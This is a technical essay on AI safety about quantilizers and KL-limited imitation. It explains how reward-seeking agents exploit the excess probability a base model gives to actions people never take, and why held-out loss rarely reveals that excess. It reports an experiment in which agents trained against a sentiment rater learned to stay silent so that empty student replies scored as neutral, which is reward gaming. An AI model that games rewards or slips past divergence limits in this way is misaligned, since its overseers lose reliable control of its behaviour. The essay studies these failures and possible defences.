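1. In an unfamiliar situation, a Bayesian imitator gives some probability to actions that the demonstrator would never take.
2. An agent in search of reward can find those actions and amplify them.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, because a short program can define one as the result of a search.
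4. An imitator that favours simple explanations is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour.

The proof uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that combines the predictions of every computable model and halves a model's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. Any model of the demonstrator can be altered so that it behaves as before until some event E first happens, and maximizes reward from then on. The altered model needs extra code to recognize E, compute the reward and specify how good a policy the search should find. If this code takes Δ bits, the altered model starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Until E happens, the two models predict every recorded action equally well, so more data doesn't change this ratio. When E happens, the imitator gives at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability to maximizing reward, so an agent can switch to that behaviour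 entirely with a divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator.

More demonstrations therefore help only by making the remaining unprecedented events harder to describe, and this happens extremely slowly. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can also imitate the base model until a suitable event occurs, which adds no divergence, and then use all of its permitted divergence afterwards.

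The size of Δ limits how far the theorem applies in practice. The paper calls the fixed part of the code small, but that part has to include a search procedure and Bayes' rule, which would take hundreds of bits in most programming languages. The limits in the paper's experiment are 10 and 20 nats, or about 14 and 29 bits. The theorem guarantees that the number of bits needed for the switch stops growing with the amount of data, but not that the switch would fit within limits this tight.

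The paper also finds that limiting total variation distance would be less safe than limiting KL divergence. Total variation distance is the amount of probability one must move to turn one distribution into the other. With a limit of 0.1, an agent can move a tenth of its probability onto the highest-reward action, even if people never take that action and the base model imitates them perfectly. A finite KL limit at least prevents any action to which the base model gives probability zero.

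### The silent teacher

In the same paper, the researchers tested whether anything similar happens in a real language model by training agents to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model was Mixtral, which dates from December 2023 and is much weaker than today's models. Mixtral also wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a second program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, and the training method gave each agent a fixed allowance of divergence from Mixtral for the whole episode. Three agents had an allowance of 20 nats and four had 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had not learned to earn much reward.

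The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student gave empty replies, which the rating program scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty replies use few tokens, so many fit into an episode, and these agents made room for more by switching from double to single line spacing. Nearly all the divergence came at the start. Once both sides had fallen silent, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added little divergence. An allowance of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing, and agents with that allowance could not reliably force empty replies, but they used most of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

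When the researchers extended the episodes to 512 tokens with the same total allowance, empty responses remained about as frequent for the 10-nat agents and became more frequent for the 20-nat agents. They advise developers to watch the total divergence, because the average per token falls as the conversation gets longer even when the behaviour doesn't improve.

They also asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the one from the less optimized teacher.

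| Pair | Less optimized teacher judged better | Less optimized teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral and 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The evidence so far doesn't show that Mixtral overestimates silence, because real teachers in the training text may be silent often enough to explain the agent's silence. If an agent always behaves in some way and stays within 10 nats of the base distribution, that distribution must give the behaviour a probability of at least e^-10, or about 1 in 22,000. The researchers find it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you," so they conclude that the agent is probably more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the text.

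The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a guess about how rare silent teachers are in the training data. Nobody counted them, and the data may well include blank templates and broken transcripts. The figure of 22,000 also applies only to an agent that is silent in every conversation. By the same argument, an agent silent in half of them would be more than 10 nats from people only if teachers were silent in fewer than one human conversation in about 1.9 billion. The 10-nat agents had only moderate success, so the true threshold for them is somewhere above 22,000.

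The experiment also leaves the third step of the theory untested, as the paper acknowledges, because silence is simple for reasons other than maximizing reward. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning under a KL limit, so the result is indirect evidence about quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 1/22,026 would have to find silence among about 22,000 ordinary Mixtral conversations, where a cheerful exchange with many short replies might score higher. The experiment does show that optimization can push a model trained on log loss into a persistent pattern that is rare in its ordinary samples, with only a modest increase in divergence.

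### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, the paper proposes a base model that never gives an action more probability than people do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes the design, which it calls a pessimistic imitator. The imitator keeps only the most plausible models of the human, instead of averaging over all possible ones, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those it kept gives it. With the leftover probability, it asks the human what to do.

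Suppose two models of the shop clerk remain equally plausible. One gives refunds, replacements and refusals probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The other gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.199, with 0.001 for posting a customer's card number online. An imitator that averaged the two would post card numbers with probability 0.0005. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower probability for each action, which gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so it never posts a card number. These probabilities sum to 0.9, and it asks the clerk in the remaining 10 per cent of cases.

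If the true model of the human is among the plausible models, the lowest probability that any of them gives an action, M(a), cannot exceed the human's probability of taking it, P(a). A parameter α determines how many models count as plausible. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among them forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the weight the imitator gave it at the start. If it does stay, any agent within a given KL limit of the imitator is within the same limit of the human. The inequality would also restore the quantilizer's guarantee, since an action's probability would be at most M(a)/q, and therefore at most P(a)/q. If these lowest probabilities summed to less than q, the quantilizer could not fill its slice and would have to ask for help with the rest.

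Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a small simulated problem, in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent. They ran the simulation 20 times for 32,768 time steps, and a client asked for a recommendation in about three of every eight steps. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. It was considerably cautious in the probabilities it assigned. At step 1,000 of one run, it gave a certain recommendation a probability of 0.11, half the true probability of 0.22.

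The theory guarantees much less. Cohen and colleagues show that the cubes of the help-seeking probabilities have a finite sum, so requests become rarer over time. But the bound on this sum grows with 1/α³. In the restaurant problem, α was 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models started with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which would allow a request at every step of any feasible run. The guarantees also require the truth to be one of the models considered, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often infeasible.

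No practical version exists for large language models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the set of plausible ones, but does not endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. It also says that an agent tied this closely to human behaviour may give up some superhuman performance.

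### Later work

Researchers have since looked for less demanding ways to use help or disagreement. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent with access to a mentor can earn high reward even where some mistakes are permanent. Its method relies on a measure of how similar two situations are. An earlier method doesn't need this measure, but it has to compute a Bayesian posterior, which is intractable without strong assumptions.

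*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the argument about unprecedented events to the designers' advantage. Its agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. If a simple event (one with a short description) has never happened, the agent cannot rule out that it would be followed by a reward of −L forever, for the same reason that the Bayesian imitator could not rule out a sudden switch to maximizing reward. When the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. If L is large enough, the agent is never the first to bring about a simple event. It also consults mentors at random, less and less often, and eventually performs about as well as the best of them almost all the time.

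The required L and the bound on how often the agent hands over control for safety both double with each extra bit in the event's description. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the agent would never take an action that all its mentors would avoid, but only if short programs can describe the mentors, which is unlikely for people. The agent is also uncomputable, avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones, and might build a successor without the same restraint.

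*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives an algorithm that can run on existing models if their output probabilities are available. It takes k models and assumes that s of them are safe. In each round, it picks a model at random and draws an output from it. The probability of accepting that output is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all k. If the algorithm accepts nothing within a set number of rounds, it abstains. Suppose there are five models, s is 3, and two of the models give the card-posting action a probability of 0.001 while the other three give it zero. The three lowest probabilities are all zero, so the algorithm never returns that action. If all five models give it 0.001, the two averages are equal and the algorithm accepts the action whenever it is drawn, so the method cannot remove an error that the models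 share.

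## Could a larger held-out set reveal the excess?

A developer who knew a model's excess mass could tell whether it was small enough for a given quantilizer. An excess of ε raises the log loss by about ε nats, but even a large held-out set usually won't reveal it. The developer doesn't know the entropy of P, random variation hides small differences, and when two models are compared, one's advantage in ordinary accuracy can outweigh a much larger excess. A larger set reduces only the random variation. But if the developer can say beforehand which actions to look for, a fairly small set is enough.

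### The unknown entropy

Held-out loss gives only the sum of the data's entropy and the model's error. If a model's average log loss on written answers is 200.001 nats, the entropy could be 200.001 nats with no error, or 200 nats with an error of 0.001. Even an unlimited supply of held-out answers would not show which.

Estimates of the entropy of text are far too rough to help. In the mid-20th century, Claude Shannon estimated it by asking people to guess the next letter of a passage. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated this with four language models. A model's average loss is an upper limit on the entropy, and this limit kept falling as the models saw more of the preceding text. On ordinary web pages it was still falling at around 10,000 characters, though for poetry it seemed to level off. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between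 Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates for natural language converge extremely slowly.

Another approach is to extrapolate from models of different sizes. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, 2026) assumed that loss is a fixed floor, the entropy, plus terms that shrink as a power of model size. They fitted the floor to the losses of 28 groups of models on recent web text. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte (roughly one character of English), but floors from 0.260 to 0.352 fitted almost as well. Floors above 0.334 were already impossible, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had reached that loss on the same text.

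The remaining range, from 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte, is 0.074 wide. The entropy of a 1,000-byte passage is therefore uncertain by about 74 nats, while an excess of 0.001 on whole passages adds 0.001 nats. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call uncertainty about the floor the most important limitation of their results.

One shortcut is to use the lowest loss that any model has achieved as an estimate of the entropy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) does this and obtains about 0.71 bits per byte, or 0.49 nats, which it acknowledges is only an upper limit. This estimate is good enough for its purpose of giving readers a rough sense of how large a divergence is, but it would be useless for detecting excess mass. The best model would have an estimated divergence of zero whatever its faults, and any excess that all the models shared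 would count as part of the entropy.

The other shortcut is to use the entropy of the model's own predictions, which equals the average loss if the model is well calibrated. A model is calibrated if the things it gives a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. But a calibrated model's entropy can still be far above the true entropy. Suppose a model of the shop clerk did not use the complaints, and always gave refunds, replacements and refusals their overall frequencies. It would be perfectly calibrated, and its entropy would match its loss. But if the complaints determined every decision, the true entropy would be zero, and both figures would be far too high. Scheibner and colleagues found that entropy and loss agreed closely in three of the four models they tested, once the models had seen enough text. They point out that this would happen if the models were very close to the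 true distribution, but that there are other possible explanations.

### How many demonstrations would it take?

Even if the developer knew that the entropy was exactly 200 nats, they would still have to measure the model's average loss precisely enough to notice an extra 0.001 nats. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for the standard error of an average score, which is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of their number. If the loss varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 20 nats, two standard errors come to 40/√n. This falls to 0.001 when √n is 40,000, so the developer needs 1.6 billion demonstrations.

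The number of held-out demonstrations needed rises with the square of the precision. In the earlier example with q = 0.001 and a tolerance of 1 per cent, the excess had to be below 0.00001. Measuring the average loss that precisely would take 16 trillion demonstrations.

The formula also assumes that the demonstrations are independent. If one person wrote many of them, or they answer the same few questions, they carry less information than the same number of independent ones. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this dependence made the standard error about three times as large. A similar factor here would raise 1.6 billion to about 15 billion.

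### A better score with a hundred times the excess

Developers usually want to choose the best of two or more candidate models, so they rarely need an absolute measurement. Comparing the models avoids much of the trouble above because their losses all contain the same entropy, which cancels when we subtract one loss from another.

Much of the random variation cancels too, provided that both models are tested on the same demonstrations. An answer that is hard for one model to predict is usually hard for the other, so the difference between their losses varies less than the losses themselves. Miller recommends analysing these paired differences wherever possible. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows the gain on a test of 164 programming problems. The smallest gap between two models that can be reliably detected is about 11 percentage points when comparing overall scores,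 about 8 when comparing problem by problem, and between 2 and 4 when also averaging over repeated attempts at each problem. Log loss doesn't need the repeated attempts, because the developer reads the probability directly from the model.

Pairing therefore makes it much easier to find out which model has the lower loss, but that model may be the more dangerous one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
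| Divergence due to ordinary errors, in nats | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| Excess mass ε | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| KL(P\|\|M), in nats | 0.0501 | 0.0401 |
| Excess actions in the output of a quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1% | 100% |

The last row assumes that the excess actions outrank everything people do. B scores 0.010 nats higher than A, although it has a hundred times as much excess. If the two models' ordinary errors are small and unrelated, the paired difference has a standard deviation of about 0.4 nats, and 6,400 demonstrations are enough for B's advantage to reach two standard errors. A larger held-out set would only make the developer more confident in choosing B.

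### Choosing models by perplexity

Language-model developers usually report held-out loss as perplexity, which is the exponential of the average log loss per token. The two measures always rank models in the same order. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this ranking can be trusted. The paper studies accuracy rather than excess mass, but its results are relevant to both.

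The theorem concerns a model that has to copy a string of zeros and ones. Suppose the model can copy every prefix of some infinite string, always giving the correct next bit a probability above one half by at least a fixed margin. Then for every sufficiently long prefix, there is another string of the same length that the model copies wrongly, although its perplexity on the two strings is almost the same. If the model copies the original with complete certainty, its log-perplexity on the wrongly copied strings tends to zero, the best possible score, as they get longer.

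The proof starts by changing one bit of a long string. An earlier result shows that such a change hardly alters a transformer's output, so the model still produces the original string, which is now wrong at that bit. The loss there may be large, but perplexity averages the loss over the whole string. In a string of a million bits, a loss of 20 nats at one bit adds only 0.00002 nats per bit to the average.

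The theorem assumes that the model always outputs its most probable bit, that numerical safeguards keep every loss finite, and that the network represents positions in the input in a way that meets a technical condition. Veličković and colleagues say that most common methods meet this condition. They add that a model that samples its output will probably still reproduce the original string instead of the altered one, if it is confident enough and the string is long enough. In our terms, this is a very large excess in that one situation, because the model puts nearly all its probability on an answer that no careful copyist would give.

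They tested the prediction on a small transformer trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits and on Gemma 3 4B, a general language model. They used two strings, one all zeros and the other identical except for a 1 at the end. As the strings grew longer, both models kept giving the all-zero string a high probability, but the probability of copying the other string correctly collapsed, and the perplexities of the two strings converged. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

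This failure comes mainly from averaging, as the paper says. The model gives the changed bit a probability below one half, so the loss on the whole string is always at least 0.69 nats, and a developer who looked at totals could see it. The ranking of A and B is a separate problem because it remains even with whole-answer losses.

The paper's second argument is closer to that problem. It considers questions with two possible answers and a model that is always equally confident in the answer it prefers. If the model is right with frequency a and its confidence is c, its average log loss is

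−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c).

A model that is right 90 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.9 has a loss of 0.325 nats. A model that is right 92 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.378 nats, so the more accurate model has the worse perplexity. At a confidence of 0.99, a model would have to be right 93.1 per cent of the time to match the first model's loss.

If people always answer correctly, all the probability on wrong answers is excess, so the same figures give the excess mass. The cautious model puts 0.1 on the wrong answer when it is right and 0.9 when it is wrong, which averages 0.18. The bolder model's average is 0.088. The cautious model therefore has the better perplexity despite having about twice the excess. This is the preference for caution that Machete described. Each of the bolder model's few mistakes adds 4.6 nats to its total loss, while the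 cautious model adds only 0.1 nats each time it puts 0.1 on the wrong answer.

To see how often choosing by perplexity gives the wrong model in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to say whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. They saved a copy after every 100 of its 5,000 training steps and compared the copies' perplexity and accuracy. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, the correlation between log perplexity and accuracy was −0.94, so copies with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so copies with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate. The most accurate copy on these long strings had one of the highest perplexities and was also one of the most confident.

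This result comes from one small network on one task, which the researchers chose because its rule is simple but transformers have trouble extending it to longer strings. That is too little evidence to expect a positive correlation in general, but it is still a reason for concern about quantilizers, because a search for high-scoring actions may well lead to situations that are rare in the training data. Perplexity was reliable only on strings like those the model had trained on, and the paper offers no replacement for it when accuracy cannot be measured.

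### Looking for named actions

The held-out test works much better when it compares M with M′, which is again M with the set S of excess actions deleted and the rest rescaled. On every demonstration outside S, M's log loss is about ε nats higher than that of M′. The entropy cancels as before, and so do the ordinary errors, because M′ has the same ones. The difference is the same for every such demonstration, so its standard deviation is zero and the 20 nats of variation from answer to answer no longer matter.

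After n demonstrations outside S, the record is therefore about e^(nε) times as probable under M′ as under M. With ε = 0.001 and 3,000 demonstrations, nε is 3, so a developer who began with even odds should favour M′ by about 20 to 1. That is far fewer demonstrations than the 1.6 billion needed for the absolute measurement.

A single demonstration inside S would overturn this, because M′ gives it probability zero. The comparison in effect checks whether people ever do anything in S, which the developer can do without calculating any losses. If people took these actions as often as M predicts, the chance of seeing none in n demonstrations would be (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about e^(−nε), which falls to 5 per cent when n reaches 3/ε. If none of 3/ε demonstrations falls in S, the developer can therefore reject M at the 5 per cent level.

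Doctors know the same calculation as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from new operations. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its probability is 3/n, for n above 30.

| Excess mass ε | Demonstrations to measure average loss to within ε | Demonstrations to test a named set |
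|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16 million | 300 |
| 0.001 | 1.6 billion | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 160 billion | 30,000 |
| 0.00001 | 16 trillion | 300,000 |

The middle column again assumes a standard deviation of 20 nats, and it also assumes that the entropy is known. The right-hand column assumes neither, but the developer needs to know how much probability M gives to the set. This is easy to read off for a single word but harder to calculate for a whole kind of answer.

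Rejecting M shows that it overestimates S, but not by how much. If M gives posting card numbers a probability of 0.001 and the clerk has not done it in 3,000 complaints, we can conclude that the clerk's rate is below about 0.001. To conclude that M overestimates the rate at least tenfold, we would need 30,000 complaints without a case. Showing that M does not overestimate S too much is harder, because the quantilizer needs an upper limit on M(S)/P(S). This requires a lower limit on P(S), which a sample with no cases of S cannot provide, however large it is.

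Using 3/n as an estimate of the human rate would be a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that an upper limit chosen to be conservative may backfire when someone uses it in later calculations. In drug safety, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance applies the rule of three to some side effects that appear only after a drug is on sale, which can make them seem more common than they are. With a quantilizer, the mistake would hide the danger. A developer who had seen no card numbers posted in 3,000 complaints, and cautiously put the clerk's rate at 0.001, would conclude that M's probability was exactly right.

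The number of demonstrations needed grows slowly with the number of sets tested. With 1,000 named sets, the developer can divide the 5 per cent by 1,000 to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm. Each set then needs about 9.9/ε demonstrations instead of 3/ε, or 9,900 for an excess of 0.001. With a million sets, each would need about 16.8/ε. So the amount of data is rarely the main difficulty for dangers that somebody can list.

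The difficulty is knowing which actions to list. The developer has to choose them without relying on the held-out record, because almost any particular 1,000-word answer will be missing from it, whether or not a person might have written it. If nobody has named the sets to test, testing for excess takes far more data because there are so many possible actions.

About 66,000 fresh human conversations without a silent teacher would have been enough to reject, at the 5 per cent level, the rate of one in 22,000 that the researchers found implausible. A developer could feasibly collect or find that many. But the trained agents first drew attention to silence. Before the training, a developer would have had no particular reason to count silent teachers rather than any other odd thing a teacher might do.

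## Do models trained on log loss overestimate rare actions, and why?

Developers can test for excess probability with a modest number of demonstrations, but only if they know which actions to look for. If they don't, it helps to know whether training on log loss tends to produce excess. Theory gives good reasons to expect some, because log loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to an action a human takes, but rises very little if the model gives a small probability to an action no human would take. Direct measurements are scarce, and most come from small or old models.

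### Insurance against an infinite loss

Suppose we record 10,000 decisions in a situation with 1,000 possible actions, but people only ever take 100 of them. The simplest model sets each action's probability to its share of the recorded decisions. If some of the 100 human actions are rare, a few will probably be missing from the record. The model will give those actions probability zero, and its held-out loss will be infinite if any of them appears in the held-out data.

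A traditional remedy is add-β smoothing, which adds a small number β to every action's count. An action that occurred n times then has the probability

(n + β) / (10,000 + 1,000β).

Every loss is now finite, but the formula gives each of the 900 actions that people never take the same probability as a human action missing from the data. Together, the 900 actions get about 0.09 per cent of the probability with β = 0.01 and about 8.2 per cent with β = 1. If they all rank above everything people do, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes one of them in 9 per cent of its decisions when β = 0.01 and in every decision when β = 1.

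A careful developer would choose β by held-out loss. Suppose ten human actions are missing from the record and people take each of them once in 10,000 decisions. The next action then has a 0.1 per cent chance of being new. The model reserves a share r of its probability for the 910 missing actions and divides it equally, since nothing in the record distinguishes them. In effect, r is a forecast of whether the next action will be new. Log loss is proper, so the best value of r is the true chance, 0.1 per cent, which corresponds to a β of about 0.011. But people never take 900 of the 910 missing actions, so nearly 99 per cent of the reserved probability is excess.

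The β that gives the best held-out score therefore still leaves an excess of about 0.001, unless the model has other information that separates the ten actions from the 900.

Alan Turing's estimate of the chance that the next action will be new is the fraction of demonstrations whose action occurred exactly once. Ten such actions among 10,000 demonstrations would give 0.1 per cent. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, applied this estimate to OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. For sequences of three or more words, the chance that the next one would be new was still substantial after 10 million sequences. A language model therefore needs to reserve some probability for new sequences, however much text it was trained on.

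### A language model as a smoothed distribution

A neural network can distribute the probability it reserves for words unseen in a context better than add-β smoothing does. For example, it can learn from other sentences that "home" may appear where it has only seen "house". But it normally cannot give any word a probability of exactly zero, because its last step, the softmax, computes probabilities with an exponential function, which is always positive.

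Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, propose thinking of a language model's forecast for the next word as a mixture,

M = λP + (1 − λ)Q,

where Q is a smoothing distribution that is close to uniform over the vocabulary. This is almost the same as the earlier mixture of P with a foreign distribution R, with ε equal to 1 − λ, except that Q also gives some probability to words people use. To score well on new text, Hewitt and colleagues argue, a model must either work out exactly which words cannot come next, which is difficult, or hedge by giving every word some probability. They suggest that training preserves the hedge because developers often go through the data only once, so every training step uses text that the model has not seen. The earlier argument about Bayesian imitators in unfamiliar situations describes a similar hedge.

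Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is an idealization. They also assume less smoothing where many different words could come next, and say this is probably their most tenuous assumption.

They illustrate the effect of smoothing with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four. Without smoothing, it generates text that is coherent over short stretches. With uniform smoothing, the text turns into nonsense as soon as the model draws a word from the uniform distribution. The resulting four-word context never occurred in training, so the model has to draw the next word from the uniform distribution too. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes neural models derailing in a similar way after a rare token.

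Developers commonly avoid this with truncation sampling, which sets the probability of some words to zero at each step and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable words. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable words whose total probability reaches p, often 0.9 or 0.95. Hewitt and colleagues interpret both as attempts to undo the smoothing. If a fifth of the probability were spread evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each word would get only 0.000004, so cutting improbable words would remove most of the excess and little else.

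Truncation greatly improves generated text. Hewitt and colleagues report scores on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human-written ones. GPT-2 small scored 0.589 with plain sampling and 0.874 with top-p, and GPT-2 medium scored 0.373 and 0.917. Only the sampling method changed within each pair, so the gain came from removing the low-probability tail of the model's distribution.

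Held-out loss can get worse even when the generated text gets better. After "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 removes every other word. A single held-out sentence about Donald Duck would make the loss infinite. Hewitt and colleagues designed η-sampling, a gentler rule that removes a word only if its probability is both below a fixed threshold and low compared with the rest of the distribution. In 294 comparisons of long documents, people preferred η-sampling's text 53 per cent of the time and top-p's 40 per cent. η-sampling also gives some words probability zero, so its held-out loss can be infinite too.

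A quantilizer might use the truncated model as its base distribution, since removing a few human actions errs on the safe side. But truncation is only a partial remedy, partly because the surviving probabilities are rescaled. After top-p with p = 0.95, rescaling can multiply a word's probability by up to 1/0.95, so a 100-word answer can become up to 169 times as probable as before. Truncation also removes excess probability only where it is thinly spread. An answer that no person would give can consist entirely of common words, each quite likely after the one before, and truncation will not remove it.

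The cut-off also changes which distribution we are discussing. Yang and Pan (2026), in *GRAFT*, found that one GPT-2 model produced uncommon words at between zero and 1.27 times the human rate, depending only on the sampling rule. Held-out loss is normally computed for the model without truncation, but the quantilizer may sample from a different distribution.

### Why a calibrated model makes errors

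Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) without assuming any particular form of smoothing. They divide plausible strings into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors, and assume that the training data contain no errors. P(E) is then zero, so the model's entire error rate, M(E), is excess probability on E.

They relate this error rate to a classification problem. Half of the examples come from P and the other half are errors picked uniformly from E, and the task is to say which are valid. The language model can serve as a classifier if we call a string valid whenever M gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

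error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − calibration gap.

The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability that M gives to the strings above the threshold and the total that P gives to them.

The proof adds the probability M puts on errors above the threshold to the probability it puts on errors below it. If the classifier accepts a fraction f of the errors, M puts more than f of its probability on those errors, because each has a probability above 1/|E|. If the classifier rejects valid strings that make up a share g of human output, M must put a probability of at least g minus the calibration gap on strings below the threshold. Valid strings there account for at most |V|/|E| of that, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest must be on errors. The sum gives the bound because f + g is twice the misclassification rate.

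Minimising log loss should reduce the calibration gap. Suppose people produce the strings above the threshold 75 per cent of the time, but M gives them a total probability of only 70 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities of those strings by a number slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the expected log loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this adjustment equals the calibration gap, so training should make the gap small if the network can approximate the adjustment. A model with a small gap must put probability on errors if it also cannot tell valid strings from errors and there are many more possible errors than valid strings.

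Birthdays are their main example. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data and follows no pattern, the model cannot distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, the error rate is at least

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration gap.

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the fraction that are the only example to answer their question. This fraction is Turing's estimate, which also determined the best reserve in the smoothing example. In the paper's summary, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once, we should expect errors on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. That is roughly right for very large N, but the guarantee is weaker for smaller N. Even with no calibration gap, the guaranteed error rate is about 8 per cent for a million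 examples and 18 per cent for 100 million. The paper also gives an algorithm with no calibration gap and an error rate close to s, so the bound cannot be improved much.

The theorem assumes a finite set of plausible strings and error-free data. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make more errors, because real training data contain falsehoods. For a model of human behaviour, though, a falsehood that people often write is part of P, so a model that repeats it at the human rate doesn't overestimate its probability. The theorem also doesn't apply in the same way after further training. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly calibrated. The paper also reproduces OpenAI's results showing that reinforcement learning made GPT-4 less well calibrated than its base model.

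The bound is a reason to expect excess mass in any good base model, and a lot of it on some questions, but it doesn't show that the excess is dangerous. For example, a wrong birthday usually scores no better than the right one, so a quantilizer would have no particular tendency to select it.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on data whose true distribution they had constructed, so they could check every statement their models generated. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from zero to 100 per cent, the share of false output rose from about zero to about 50 per cent.

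They then deliberately made the models overconfident by repeating some training examples. In one experiment they used T5-small, a small neural language model, and made-up biographies, 28 per cent of which appeared only once. Repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times in the last stage of training cut false output by about 40 per cent, but it worsened the model's KL divergence from the training data, calculated on groups of statements with similar probabilities. A developer who chose models by this divergence would have rejected the version that produced false output less often.

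The method is not a reliable general fix. With two GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased false output, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent.

### An artificial language with known probabilities

To find out which strings a language model overestimates, we need their true probabilities, which nobody knows for human text. LeBrun and colleagues avoided this problem by using one language model to define the true probabilities for another. They trained a GPT-2 medium network on 1.5 million sentences from OpenWebText and treated its output as an artificial language, so they could compute the exact probability of every string. They sampled at a temperature of 0.85, which made the language slightly more predictable by shifting probability from unlikely words to likely ones.

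They then trained new GPT-2 networks of several sizes and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text one step at a time) on a million sequences from this language. For each of 500,000 fresh sequences x, they compared the model's probability M(x) with the true probability P(x) by calculating ln M(x) − ln P(x), which is negative if the model underestimates x and positive if it overestimates it.

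All the models underestimated the probabilities of most test sequences, and the error was larger for rarer ones. But on the training sequences, GPT-2 medium matched the true probabilities almost perfectly after about five passes through the data. LeBrun and colleagues also trained GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and the LSTM on 30 million sequences, adding 500,000 new ones at a time, and the underestimation shrank at first and then levelled off. Starting from GPT-2 models already trained on ordinary text did not remove it either.

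Every imperfect model M underestimates on average when we test it on samples from the target P, because the mean of ln M(x) − ln P(x) over those samples is −KL(P||M), which is negative whenever M differs from P. The flawed model of the shop clerk does so too, although it has no excess mass. This does not explain why the error grew with rarity, or why the models did not overestimate the most common sequences. It also does not show where the missing probability went, which might have been to other fluent sentences.

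To look for overestimation, LeBrun and colleagues made 30 successive random changes to each test sequence. Each change swapped two tokens, deleted one, inserted one or replaced one. They kept the result of every change, which gave them 15 million perturbed sequences, and scored these with the GPT-2 medium model trained on 30 million sequences. On average, the model's probabilities were about right after a few changes, then increasingly too high as the number of changes grew.

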